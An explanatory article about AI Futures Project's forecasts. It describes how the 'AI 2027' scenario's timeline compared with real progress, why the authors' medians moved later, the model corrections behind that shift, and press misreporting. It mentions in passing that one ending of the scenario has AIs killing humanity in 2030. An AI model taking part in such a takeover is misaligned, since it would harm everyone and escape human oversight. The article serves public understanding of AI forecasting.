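# Why AI Futures said AI progress ran slower than AI 2027 depicted

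## What AI 2027 depicted and what its authors forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop between mid-2025 and 2030. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting non-profit, published it on 3 April 2025. In the story, AI systems take over the programming at a leading American AI company in March 2027, take over AI research that summer, and by December surpass the best humans at every cognitive task. Many people read it, and its dates became a standard for judging how fast AI was progressing. In November 2025 its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that real progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, and at the end of December the project published a new forecasting model with later dates.

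AI 2027 presented a story alongside a set of probability forecasts, and the story depicted faster progress than its authors' central estimates. The meaning of "slower" therefore depends on which one is the baseline.

Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, had earlier worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, three colleagues wrote the content with him: Eli Lifland, who then ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative; Thomas Larsen, founder of an AI safety advocacy group; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard computer science student who specialised in chip production. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text to make it readable. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) said they wanted to be as concrete and quantitative as possible, even though this meant depicting one of many possible futures.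 They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and discarded one complete version before writing the one they published.

### The dated steps

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that represents whichever American firm is ahead, with its rivals three to nine months behind. The table lists the steps in the scenario that people later compared with actual events. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, lists the dates of the milestones from March 2027 onward and explains the reasoning behind them.

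The right-hand column shows the AI research speed-up, which is how many times faster the company improves its AI software with AI's help than without it. At 1.5x, one week of work with AI yields as much progress as a week and a half without it.

| Date in the story | What happens | AI research speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents reach the public and prove unreliable; coding agents sometimes save hours or days of work | none given |
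| Late 2025 | OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1, a model that is especially good at helping with AI research | none given |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 automates a good deal of routine coding | 1.5x |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the top human research engineers | 3x |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder | 4x |
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute usefully | 10x |
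| August to September 2027 | Agent-4 is a superhuman AI researcher | 25x, then about 50x |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | 2,000x, in Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate for this milestone |

In the first row, an "agent" is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, such as ordering a meal or adding up a budget spreadsheet. The authors expected agents to be impressive in demonstrations but inconsistent in practice. The early 2026 chapter is titled "Coding Automation", but the automation is only partial. Agent-1 solves well-specified programming problems very quickly but fails at long tasks, even simple ones, like beating a video game it has not played before. AI 2027 compares it to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management.

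For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores, and it calls this part of the forecast substantially more grounded than what follows. From 2027 it projects faster progress than those trends imply, because in the scenario AI is by then doing much of the research. Comparing the scenario with the world in late 2025 therefore tests the extended trends and, at most, the first signs of the AI-driven research that leads to the scenario's dramatic later events.

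### How AI speeds up AI research in the story

The mechanism is a feedback loop. AI writes the code for experiments, so researchers run more of them each week and find better algorithms sooner. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same hardware. That model writes even better code, and at some point it also starts choosing the experiments.

Early in the loop, research speeds up much less than coding does. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research as a whole only about five times faster (the scenario has four times). Someone still has to decide what to try, wait for the experiment to run on a limited supply of chips, and work out what the result means, and faster coding does little to speed up those steps. The scenario also attributes only about half of AI progress to better algorithms. The other half comes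 from growth in computing power, which AI labour does not speed up in the short run. The 10x research speed-up of June 2027 therefore makes overall progress only about five times faster, and by the same arithmetic the 1.5x of early 2026 comes to roughly 1.25x.

Later in the year, AI 2027 depicts extremely fast progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that human researchers alone, with no extra computing power, would take about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher (with a 15% chance that the first such coder would already qualify). When they simulated this step with AI systems helping, and the speed-up climbing from 5x towards 25x, the median was about four months. They estimated that humans would take 19 years to reach the next step, an AI vastly better than any human researcher, but the story covers it in three months.

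They were uncertain about these figures. Even assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, their median forecast for superintelligence was April 2028, four months after the date in the story, and their 80% interval ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100. The loop's structure matters more here than any single figure, because each stage supplies the labour for the next. If AI helps researchers less in 2025 and 2026 than the authors assumed, every later stage is delayed.

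### Measures and milestones

Much of the later argument depends on time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. An AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person one hour, though the AI may need far less time. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the scenario's coding forecast, started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which METR had measured for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. METR found that the 50% horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and roughly twice as fast since 2024. It is much harder to estimate the horizon required for full coding automation. Lifland's median estimate, on an extended version of METR's tasks, was 10 years, and Jurkovic's was a month and a half.

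Coding speed-up, or uplift, is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it, so 1x means no effect. It is usually much larger than the AI research speed-up, for the reasons above. Besides coding, AI research requires research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the story, Agent-2 is close to the best humans at engineering, but its research taste only matches that of a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist.

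Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, multiplied by a factor for how efficient the algorithms and data have become. If a company doubles the efficiency of its algorithms and trains on the same chips for the same time, effective compute doubles. On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said he would rather relate capability to these inputs than to the date, because investment and hiring will not grow at today's rates forever, which would slow progress, while automated research could speed it up.

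The main milestone of the April 2025 forecast was the superhuman coder (SC). Loosely, this is AI that does any coding job at a leading AI company as well as its best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. The exact definition requires that the company can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks on average 30 times faster than the best of those engineers.

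In December 2025 the project switched to a weaker milestone, the automated coder (AC). AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines an AC as AI that, with no human programmers, gets as much coding done as the company's human programmers would with no AI. A company at that point would rather lose all its programmers than stop using AI for coding. An AC can arrive well before an SC, so forecasts for the two are not directly comparable.

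Next comes the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which can do all AI research, making human researchers unnecessary. The April 2025 definition again required 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers, while the December one requires only that the AI match the best human researchers. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work, and the authors use it as their working definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their test is whether the AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months of preparation. Superintelligence comes later and exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and an ordinary professional. The authors call the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence "takeoff".

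### The most likely year and the median

AI 2027 is set in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median for AGI when drafting began in early 2024, as it had been since he joined OpenAI in late 2022. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo thought at the time that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks in which it had to notice and correct its own mistakes. Kokotajlo thought companies had barely begun to train for that, so a few more orders of magnitude of such training might be enough. METR's trend did not influence the choice of year, since the authors had mostly finished writing before METR published it.

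In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, to 2028. He said he did so mainly because of an argument from Lifland and Jurkovic about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. The scenario kept its dates because moving everything back a year would have meant a great deal of rewriting, and because 2027 was still the mode of his forecast, the single most likely year.

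The mode falls earlier than the median when a forecast has a long tail on the late side. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later decades and the possibility that it never arrives. The mode is 2027, the year with the highest probability. The median is in the middle of 2029, because the cumulative probability is 30% at the end of 2027, 45% at the end of 2028, and 50% halfway through 2029. This forecaster can call 2027 the most likely year and still think there is a 70% chance that AGI won't arrive by the end of that year. Forecasts of a technology that seems close tend to have this shape, because it can arrive only a little early but may arrive decades late.

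The actual forecasts of April 2025 leaned the same way. Lifland's median for the arrival of the superhuman coder was 2030 (80% interval 2026 to after 2050), Jurkovic's was 2028 (2026 to 2040), and Kokotajlo's was also 2028. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch gave 2033. In these all-things-considered forecasts, each person adjusted the models' output by judgement. The two versions of Lifland's own model gave 2027 and 2028, and he added two years or more because he suspected that the framework was poor or had left something out.

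For AGI, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) records medians at publication of 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. (Both moved later during 2025, and the project's forecasts moved earlier again in 2026.)

Before progress fell behind the scenario, *AI 2027* had already said in its first footnote that its authors' median date for AGI was somewhat later than the one in the story, which depicted "something like our mode". In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander told readers to think of it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning faster than about four outcomes in five.

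But a casual reader could easily have missed this. The year was in the title, and Kokotajlo did not always add the qualification. In a New York Times piece that also ran as The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), he predicted autonomous agents "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". The AI Futures Project added a note about this to the scenario's front page in November 2025, and conceded in January 2026 that it had not reported its earlier median forecasts very prominently.

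AI 2027 depicts a superhuman coder arriving 23 months after the scenario's publication. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 39 months and Lifland's was 63, if a median given as a year, such as "2028", means the middle of that year, which is how Lifland plots such figures. As a rough calculation that assumes a constant pace, progress at about 60% of the scenario's speed would have matched Kokotajlo's April 2025 forecast, and progress at a little over a third of its speed would have matched Lifland's.

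## What Kokotajlo and AI Futures said, and what newspapers reported

When AI 2027 came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, their medians were December 2030 and January 2035. They gave several reasons during that time. Newspapers then combined some of them and printed them alongside reasons from people outside the project.

### The statements in order

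Lifland was the first to push back his forecast, moving it from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025. He cited corrections to the April timelines model and "downlift", which means that programmers work more slowly with AI than without it.

In August, Kokotajlo wrote that he had talked about timelines with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and "directionally" agreed with Greenblatt's view. He put his own median at about the end of 2029. Luisa Rodriguez recorded an interview with him on 9 September, titled *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*. According to its summary, he argued that AGI could arrive by 2029, which is consistent with the median he gave in August.

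His best-known statement came in November, in a short post on X. "Things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario," he wrote. He added that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still", and that his usual answer had become "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The post named no event or measurement that had changed his mind, and it did not say how much slower. (By mid-2026 the project had a number for this. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put real progress at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace.)

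The AI Futures Project published its new forecasting model on 31 December 2025. On 27 January 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead published a clarification of how their views had changed. The table is based on that clarification, except for the reason for Kokotajlo's January estimate, which comes from the December post. All dates in the table are medians for AGI, defined as TED-AI.

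| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: the argument about gaps between benchmarks and real work, which had persuaded him in February. Lifland: the April model, plus extra time for its possible flaws |
| July 2025 | no new figure | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to the April model, and downlift |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | no new figure | Kokotajlo: broad agreement with Greenblatt |
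| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events "somewhat slower" than the scenario. Lifland: intermediate results from the new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Kokotajlo: mostly deference to the new model. Lifland: the finished model, adjusted by judgement |

If a forecast that gives only a year means the middle of that year, Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by three and a half. About two years of Kokotajlo's shift came before the project published the new model. The model may still have contributed to that earlier shift, since Lifland was already using its intermediate results in November and Kokotajlo may have been too.

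In the record that the project compiled, neither Kokotajlo's median nor Lifland's had moved later before 2025. Kokotajlo's had come down from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022, and Lifland's from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. The revisions took Lifland back to where he had been in mid-2024 and Kokotajlo to about where he had been in late 2020.

The December post was mostly about an earlier milestone, the automated coder (AC), whose dates are easy to confuse with those in the table. According to the AI Futures Project, the model with Lifland's settings gave late 2030 for the AC. He moved this to mid-2032 to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He moved the model's AGI date a year and a half earlier, to January 2035, because the model leaves out AI's help with hardware research and with the wider economy. Kokotajlo's settings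 gave an AC in about 2029. Comparing Lifland's mid-2032 AC date with his April AGI median of 2031 would suggest that his forecast had moved by about a year, but his AGI forecast had moved by more than three.

### Slower events and a better model

Kokotajlo's November post compared actual AI progress with the AI 2027 scenario, while the December post revised the authors' estimate of how long the steps in that scenario take. Either could have happened without the other. If AI had matched the scenario throughout 2025, the authors could still have found faults in their April model and moved their dates later. And because the scenario ran faster than their own forecasts, actual progress could fall somewhat behind it without giving them a reason to change their dates.

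In the December post, the authors wrote that improvements to the model had produced "a larger change in our views than the new empirical evidence". In one of their comparisons, which uses Lifland's settings, the model's date for a superhuman coder moved five years later. Only about 0.6 years of that came from measured time horizons growing more slowly than the April model had assumed. Most of the rest came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can fully automate coding, and from more cautious assumptions about computing power and staff.

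In his own section of the post, Kokotajlo wrote that the model conflicted with his intuitions, and that he had lengthened his timelines because he thought his intuitions were probably wrong. He did not trust the model very much, but there was no other single method he trusted more. His intuitive picture was still "basically the same sequence of events described in AI 2027", perhaps taking a year or two longer and with no company as far ahead of its rivals as OpenBrain is in the story.

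In late 2025 he also noted that METR's time-horizon trend had been steeper since 2024 than before, and that progress on other benchmarks had sped up too. He expected the speedup to fade because he attributed it to companies rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which they could not keep doing at the same rate. But he had private information pointing towards somewhat shorter timelines, and he expected his next revision to go in that direction, which it did in 2026.

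The slowdown that made the headlines was a fairly small part of the reasons Lifland and Kokotajlo gave. Lifland cited one piece of new real-world evidence, downlift, along with corrections to his model. Kokotajlo cited a conversation, a general impression that things were going slower, and then the model. His impression may have rested on a good deal of evidence, but he did not set out that evidence in these statements.

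### The January coverage

Most of the newspaper articles followed the December model. The Guardian's *Leading AI Expert Delays Timeline for Its Possible Destruction of Humanity* (2026), published on 6 January, reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". It gave the early 2030s as the new date for autonomous coding, "as opposed to 2027", and 2034 for superintelligence. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* carried the same text. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* also gave 2034 and wrote of "about a three-year delay". A Washington Post piece was titled "The world has a few more years", and the Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left".

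The Guardian and the Independent both quoted Kokotajlo's "somewhat slower" post in their reports on the model, and the Independent introduced it with the words "Explaining the revision". He had written the post in November, weeks before the AI Futures Project published the model. Readers would have concluded that the dates changed because AI had slowed down, but the December post gave a different explanation. The project did not include this among the errors it listed in January, though it has probably caused more confusion than any of them about why the forecasts moved.

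The project listed three errors. It said that the Guardian, the business magazine Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that its authors were confident about 2027. Inc went furthest, and a repost of its article, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), opens by claiming that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. In the scenario, AI has only just taken over programming by that month, and the AIs kill humanity in 2030 in one of the possible endings. The charge is less fair to the Guardian, which told readers that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines.

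The second complaint was that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared an old mode, 2027, with a new figure that was closer to a middle estimate. The new figure came from running the model once with every setting at its median value. A comparison like this shows a delay even when nobody has changed their mind. On the day AI 2027 came out, a reporter could have compared the scenario's 2027 with Lifland's AGI median of 2031 and reported a four-year delay.

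Kokotajlo's median estimate for AGI moved later by two and a half years and Lifland's by three and a half, so the Independent's "about a three-year delay" reasonably describes both. The Guardian's pair of dates for autonomous coding is harder to defend because it compares the most likely year, 2027, with a date close to Lifland's central estimate, the early 2030s.

The third error was that the same four newspapers presented Lifland's forecast as Kokotajlo's. The model's website let visitors choose the settings, but at first it displayed Lifland's by default. The mistake made Kokotajlo look more cautious than he was, because his own settings gave earlier dates. They put the automated coder at about 2029, while the Guardian had reported the early 2030s.

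The project accepted some of the blame. A note in the corner of the website had identified the settings as Lifland's, but the project said comparing modes and medians was "tricky", partly because it had given its new mode little prominence. It changed the website's default settings to Kokotajlo's.

### Who spoke of jagged performance and inertia

Two other explanations now associated with the revision came from Malcolm Murray, an AI risk management specialist who helped write the International AI Safety Report and was quoted in the Guardian's article. One is that AI's abilities are jagged, meaning that it does very well on some tasks and poorly on others that people find no harder. The other is that the real world changes slowly even when the technology is ready.

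Murray was describing other people's reasons, not Kokotajlo's. He said that "a lot of other people" had been pushing their timelines out over the past year "as they realise how jagged AI performance is". He said AI would need many more practical skills that are useful in real-world complexity for a scenario like AI 2027 to happen, and that people were starting to see the "enormous inertia in the real world" that would delay complete societal change. Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, said in the same article that having a superintelligent computer devoted to military activity does not mean a government can fit it into strategic documents compiled over 20 years. Henry Papadatos, who directs the French non-profit SaferAI, said only that the term AGI had lost much of its meaning now that AI systems were already quite general.

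These remarks appeared between paragraphs about Kokotajlo's new dates. At least one newsletter, NextWave AI, later attributed a similar reason to him, reporting that he and his collaborators had "acknowledged that AI progress has been more uneven and unpredictable than expected". They gave no such reason in the December post or the January clarification.

In December, Kokotajlo wrote that he was "very unimpressed" by discussion of the limits of current AI methods, because AI had overcome one supposed limit after another in the previous ten years. He made partial exceptions for learning continually on the job and learning from small amounts of data, where AI systems might still be far behind humans. He thought both problems might be solved within a few years, and he was not sure that either had to be solved before AI research could accelerate dramatically.

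The forecasters' argument about gaps between benchmarks and real work is the closest to Murray's first point. But Kokotajlo already accepted that argument before AI 2027 came out, so it cannot explain why his median later moved from 2028 to 2030. Murray could still be right about AI even if he was not describing the forecasters' views.

### The dispute over the title

The November post also revived a complaint that the title had misled people. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of the scenario, wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that American policy had grown up around "an idea that was never grounded in a sound analysis of AI". He reported that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry at having been, in Marcus's words, "sold a bill of goods". Transformer's review of the year, *The worst (and funniest)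 AI takes of 2025*, said the title "suggested a clear takeaway", that AGI would arrive by 2027 if trends continued, and contrasted this with Kokotajlo's statement that his timelines had been longer all along. It also quoted an OpenAI employee known as Roon, who reacted with "bro what".

Marcus claimed that Kokotajlo had come to believe AGI would probably not arrive this decade. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2030, so this was barely true, if the decade ends with 2029. But Marcus also wrote that AGI was not coming in President Trump's second term "and never was", and Kokotajlo did not believe that. In December, Kokotajlo still gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 alone.

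The project formally replied that it had never been confident about 2027 and had emphasised its uncertainty several times in the scenario. In online exchanges with critics, Lifland argued that a scenario can fairly use the most likely year if that year falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors are open about the choice. He said the team had given Kokotajlo the final say on dates and that nobody had explicitly picked 2027 to help the scenario spread. He conceded, though, that it would have been reasonable to push for a date between his view and Kokotajlo's.

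Kokotajlo said that the team had surveyed its members to choose the scenario's name. His first choice had been "What 2027 Looks Like", and in hindsight he thought only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better. When another critic urged him to rename the scenario, he was reluctant, saying that renaming it had serious drawbacks as a way to draw attention to something the team had been saying from the start. He preferred to publish a second scenario of similar size, set around 2032, to represent Lifland's median.

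Lifland's test is sensible, and the choice of year passes the first half of it. The critics have a point about the second half, openness. The authors disclosed their later medians in a footnote and in some interviews, but everyone who heard of the scenario heard the year. Ross Douthat's *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025) shows how little the interviews helped. Kokotajlo told Douthat in May 2025 that his guess was more like 2028, but the New York Times ran the conversation under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination".

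## How the revised forecasting model produced later dates

With Lifland's median settings, the April 2025 model reached a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the December 2025 model reached one in December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the copy of the December post that includes readers' comments, divides the five years roughly like this:

| Change from the April model | Delay |
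|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before full coding automation | 2 years |
| New estimates for other settings, mostly the growth of time horizons | 1 year, of which 0.6 reflects slow growth in measured 80% horizons |
| Slower projected growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments counted as an input to research | 1 year |

Only 0.6 years of the shift to later dates is based on new measurements. The authors noted that this figure is one-sided because it ignores 50% horizons, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had just done well. The other changes corrected mistakes or reflected new judgements about things nobody had measured well.

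### From 15 minutes to January 2027

The April model extended a single trend from the 15-minute time horizon METR had measured to the 10-year horizon Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need. Lifland and Jurkovic counted 2,000 working hours in a year, so the horizon had to become 80,000 times longer, which takes a little over 16 doublings.

They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run figure of about seven months and its figure of 3.5 months since 2024. The model then branched. In one branch every doubling took 4.5 months, which is ordinary exponential growth. In the other, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before: 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6. Forecasters call this superexponential growth. The time needed for n doublings is then

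months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

In this branch, 16.3 doublings take about 37 months, compared with 73 months in the exponential branch. Lifland gave each branch a 45% chance and left 10% for growth that slows down.

Besides reaching the horizon, a superhuman coder must be much faster and cheaper than a human engineer. The model added four months for that, bringing the total to 41 months in the fast branch. These are months of progress at the 2024 rate, but the model assumed that AI would raise that rate. The speed-up in AI research rose from 1.1x at the start to 8.5x when the superhuman coder arrived. Better algorithms accounted for only half of AI progress, so the overall pace, which was the average of the speed-up and 1, rose from 1.05x to 4.75x.

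By a rough calculation, this rising pace fits 41 months of progress into about 21. The model subtracted another month because companies have better AI internally than they have released. Counting the remaining 20 months from April 2025 gives December 2026, which is within a month of the date the authors' own simulation gave.

With exponential growth, the April model predicted a superhuman coder in September 2028. The new model's date is three and a quarter years later than that, but the authors compared it with the April model's faster, superexponential branch because the new model's median settings are also superexponential. When Lifland ran thousands of simulations of the April model with varied settings, the median date was August 2027.

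The formula for the fast branch never gives a total above 45 months, however many doublings it includes. Raising the requirement from a 10-year horizon to an infinite one would therefore add only eight months, before accounting for any help from AI. The result depends much more on the 10% figure than on how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs.

### The speed-up between now and the superhuman coder

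In the April model, AI's help cut the wait almost in half, so it mattered how quickly that help grew. The model used estimates for the two ends, 1.1x and 8.5x, and a formula to interpolate between them.

Lifland meant to interpolate the extra speed, the part above 1x. On that rule, moving from 10% extra to 20% extra takes as much progress as moving from 100% to 200%. The code interpolated the whole multiplier instead. It treated the move from 1.1x to 2.2x, which is from 10% extra to 120% extra, as no harder than the move from 2.2x to 4.4x. If x is the fraction of the way to a superhuman coder, the two rules are

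intended: speed-up = 1 + 0.1 × 75ˣ

in the code: speed-up = 1.1 × 7.73ˣ

| Progress towards a superhuman coder | Intended speed-up | Speed-up in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.1x | 1.1x |
| One quarter | 1.29x | 1.83x |
| Halfway | 1.87x | 3.06x |
| Three quarters | 3.55x | 5.10x |
| Superhuman coder | 8.5x | 8.5x |

The coded rule and the one Lifland intended have the same start and end values, which may be why nobody noticed the error. At the halfway point, the code set AI progress at about twice the 2024 pace, whereas Lifland had intended about 1.4 times. The error compounded because faster progress also brought the later, larger speed-ups forward. Fixing it made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later.

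In the December comparison, the bug accounts for only half of the reduction in early speed-ups. The other half is there because the authors decided that even the intended rule had been too optimistic. They had little evidence to base this on. Researchers at AI companies reported large productivity gains, but METR had found that programmers overestimate how much AI helps them.

### Diminishing returns to research

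The April model also overestimated the effect of each speed-up. If AI permanently doubled a company's research effort, the model assumed that software would improve twice as fast from then on. In practice, researchers find the easy improvements first, and later ones take more work.

A standard equation from the economics of growth captures this, and the December model uses a version of it. Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power, and let R be research effort. Then

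growth rate of S = R ÷ Sᵝ

The exponent β sets how much harder each improvement makes the next one. If β is zero, Sᵝ is always 1 and the growth rate depends on effort alone, as the April model implied. The authors wrote that they had not realised they were assuming this. If β is above zero, the growth rate falls as S rises, unless effort rises enough to offset this.

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose that β is 1 and that research effort and software efficiency were both already doubling every year. At the start of year one, AI doubles research effort, on top of its usual growth, and gives no further help.

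| Time since AI doubled research effort | Efficiency without AI's help | Efficiency with AI, no diminishing returns | Efficiency with AI and diminishing returns | Growth rate in the last case, relative to no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2x |
| 1 year | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1.33x |
| 2 years | 4 | 16 | 7 | 1.14x |
| 3 years | 8 | 64 | 15 | 1.07x |

Without diminishing returns, the company is three years ahead of schedule after three years, and its lead keeps growing. With diminishing returns, the growth rate doubles and then falls back, and the company's lead never exceeds one year. Progress stays fast only if AI keeps adding more effort. AI does this in both models, so the feedback loop continues, but each turn of the loop produces less progress.

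Lifland had already made this correction in May 2025, after suggestions from a reader named Peter Johnson. By itself it moved the time-horizon model's median 13 months later, and together with several smaller changes it moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029. The December comparison starts from the April version, so the five years include this correction, even though the project had already published it.

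### How the December model works

The new model calculates the speed-up from an account of how AI companies do research, instead of using a rule to fill it in between two dates. A METR researcher who discussed the model with its authors set out the equations in a comment on the post.

1. The model plots METR's time horizons against effective compute and extends the trend until the horizon is long enough for an automated coder. This fixes how much effective compute full coding automation requires.
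2. It estimates what share of coding tasks AI can do at each lower level of effective compute. The share follows an S-shaped curve that reaches 100% at the automated coder and matches the authors' estimate of AI's present effect on coding.
3. It combines the coding done by people and by AI, and then combines the total with the computing power available for experiments. The result is how much experimental work the company gets through.
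4. It multiplies this by research taste to get research effort, which raises software efficiency with diminishing returns.
5. Software efficiency multiplied by training computation gives the new effective compute, and the cycle repeats.

In step 3, partial automation speeds up coding much less than it might seem. The model treats coding tasks as poor substitutes for one another, so the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress. Suppose AI does half of all coding tasks instantly and at no cost, and all the programmers move to the other half. With the model's default settings, this is equivalent to having 2.8 times as many programmers. But a larger team doesn't finish proportionally sooner, because programmers duplicate effort and wait for one another. The model accounts for this by taking the square root of 2.8, so coding gets only 1.7 times faster.

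The supply of chips for experiments also limits software progress. The April model calculated that progress from labour alone. The December model uses both coding and experiment compute as inputs, and more of one only partly makes up for a shortage of the other. If the two inputs carried equal weight (an assumption made here for illustration), coding 1.7 times faster would yield about 1.3 times as much experimental work. Automating 90% of coding tasks would make coding 5.6 times faster and yield about 2.2 times as much experimental work.

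That is the main reason AI accelerates research later in the new model than in the old one. The size of the effect is very uncertain. The estimated 90% range for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research, without extra chips, was 2 to 201 times.

Computing power and staff also grow more slowly in the new model, because AI Futures expected companies to run into limits on chip production, investment, energy and recruitment. The April model also included a slowdown, with growth in computing power halving from 2029 and growth in the number of researchers slowing from about 2028. But its fast branch produced a superhuman coder by January 2027, too early for either change to affect the date. In the December model, the coder arrives late enough for the slowdown to affect it. The four causes of delay therefore interact, since anything that postpones the coder gives the slowdown more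 time to delay it further.

The changes to time-horizon settings partly cancelled out. Lifland now required a horizon of about 125 years for an automated coder, compared with the 10 years he had required for a superhuman coder. He also lengthened the present doubling time from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6. Both changes pushed the forecast later. He pulled it earlier by putting more weight on superexponential growth than the 45% he had given it in April, though each doubling now became 8% easier instead of 10%, which reduced the effect.

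A rough calculation gives early 2030 as the date when AI reaches an 80% horizon of 125 years. OpenAI's GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes in August 2025, which is 19 doublings short. If the first doubling takes 5.5 months and each later one takes 8% less time than the one before, all 19 take about 55 months at the present pace of progress. Slower growth in computing power and staff delays that date, and AI's help with research brings it forward. The full model's forecast was late 2030 for the automated coder and December 2031 for the superhuman coder, which has to be far more efficient.

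The METR researcher thought that even a three-year horizon, let alone a 125-year one, was "complete overkill" for coding good enough that experiments and research taste became the bottleneck. One of the model's authors agreed that 125 years was too long and used a lower figure. Superexponential growth reduces the effect of this disagreement, because reaching an infinite horizon would take only about 14 months longer than reaching one of 125 years.

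The new model also had a slower takeoff, which delayed AGI further. In the April version, each doubling of the AI research speed-up took about 30% less time than the previous one, so progress accelerated faster and faster once AI had taken over research. In the December version's median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if improving research taste were the only thing driving progress. Takeoff slowed mainly because the authors lowered their estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, based on how fast AI had passed through the human range on other measures. Growing computing power offset some of this slowdown. The new model still gave a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median.

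### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the April model, calling it "bad" in the title. Titotal argued that a model people might base life decisions on should either have a strong conceptual justification or have been validated against data, and that this one met neither condition. In its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, written shortly before the new model came out, AI Futures Project conceded several errors but rejected titotal's overall judgment. The project paid titotal and Peter Johnson $500 each for finding mistakes.

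Titotal mainly criticized the superexponential curve, which reaches an infinite time horizon after a fixed period regardless of the starting horizon. Even if AI in early 2025 could only manage tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds, the curve would reach infinity 45 months later. Lifland replied that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much weaker AI would start with much slower doublings, shifting the whole curve later.

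That answers the nanosecond example but leaves the underlying problem. Two settings largely determine the date, and one of them, the rate at which doublings get easier, is mostly guesswork.

Lifland gave two reasons for expecting doublings of the time horizon to get easier. First, an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth would never reach. Second, long tasks draw on a common set of skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can do a 1,000-year task should need little more to do a 2,000-year one. He admitted that the project's thinking on this had been underdeveloped in April.

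These arguments make it plausible that growth speeds up eventually, but they don't show when or by how much. Lifland tested the setting by estimating how much harder some doublings are than others, without knowing what his answers would imply. They implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last when he compared hours with weeks, and 30% easier when he compared weeks with years. He kept a single figure of 8%, partly because 30% fitted past data badly.

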